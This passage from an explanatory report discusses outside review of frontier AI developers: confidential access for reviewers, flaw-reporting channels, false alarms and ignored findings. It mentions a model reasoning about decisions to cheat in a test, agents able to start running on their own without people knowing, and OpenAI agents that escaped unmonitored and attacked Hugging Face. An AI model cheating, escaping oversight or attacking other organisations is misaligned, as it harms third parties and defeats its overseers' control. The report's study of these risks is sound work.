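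These reasons justify confidentiality better than they justify refusing a review, because a reviewer can read secret material and tell the public whether it matters. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted such an arrangement for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They gave METR information about how they used AI agents internally, and METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that Congress should make outside evaluation compulsory rather than leave the choice to developers.

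In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue that users and independent researchers whom developers haven't invited to test an AI model often have no clear way to report a flaw, and may break a company's terms of use by looking for one. They propose a standard form for reports, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a centre that passes reports to every developer whose models may have the same flaw. The centre would help because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. The paper doesn't include a trial of this system, so it can't show how many serious flaws the system would catch.

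### False alarms and ignored findings

An open invitation can attract a lot of bad reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after people flooded them with reports, many of them written by AI. Fewer than one in 20 of the reports they received in 2025 described a real security flaw. Outsiders had sent much more useful reports before then, so the problem was mostly that AI had made worthless reports very easy to write.

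Expert reviewers raise false alarms too, because they know less about the system than its developers do. METR dropped several objections to the 2026 sabotage report after Anthropic privately explained something the report left out. For example, METR had asked for evidence on whether the model openly reasons about its decisions to cheat, and Anthropic replied that in the relevant test it generally did. Answering the objections took some of Anthropic's time but also showed where the report was unclear.

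An outside reviewer's involvement can also give false reassurance if the reviewer does little work. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, but it missed the fire risk along with everyone else. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported the safety case without properly reading the reports behind it.

Even a good review is of little use if nobody acts on it. METR's Frontier Risk Report came out in May 2026, about two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main finding, that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start running on their own without people knowing. METR worded this cautiously and hadn't predicted an attack on another company, but OpenAI had taken part in the study, and in July it was not monitoring the model that escaped.
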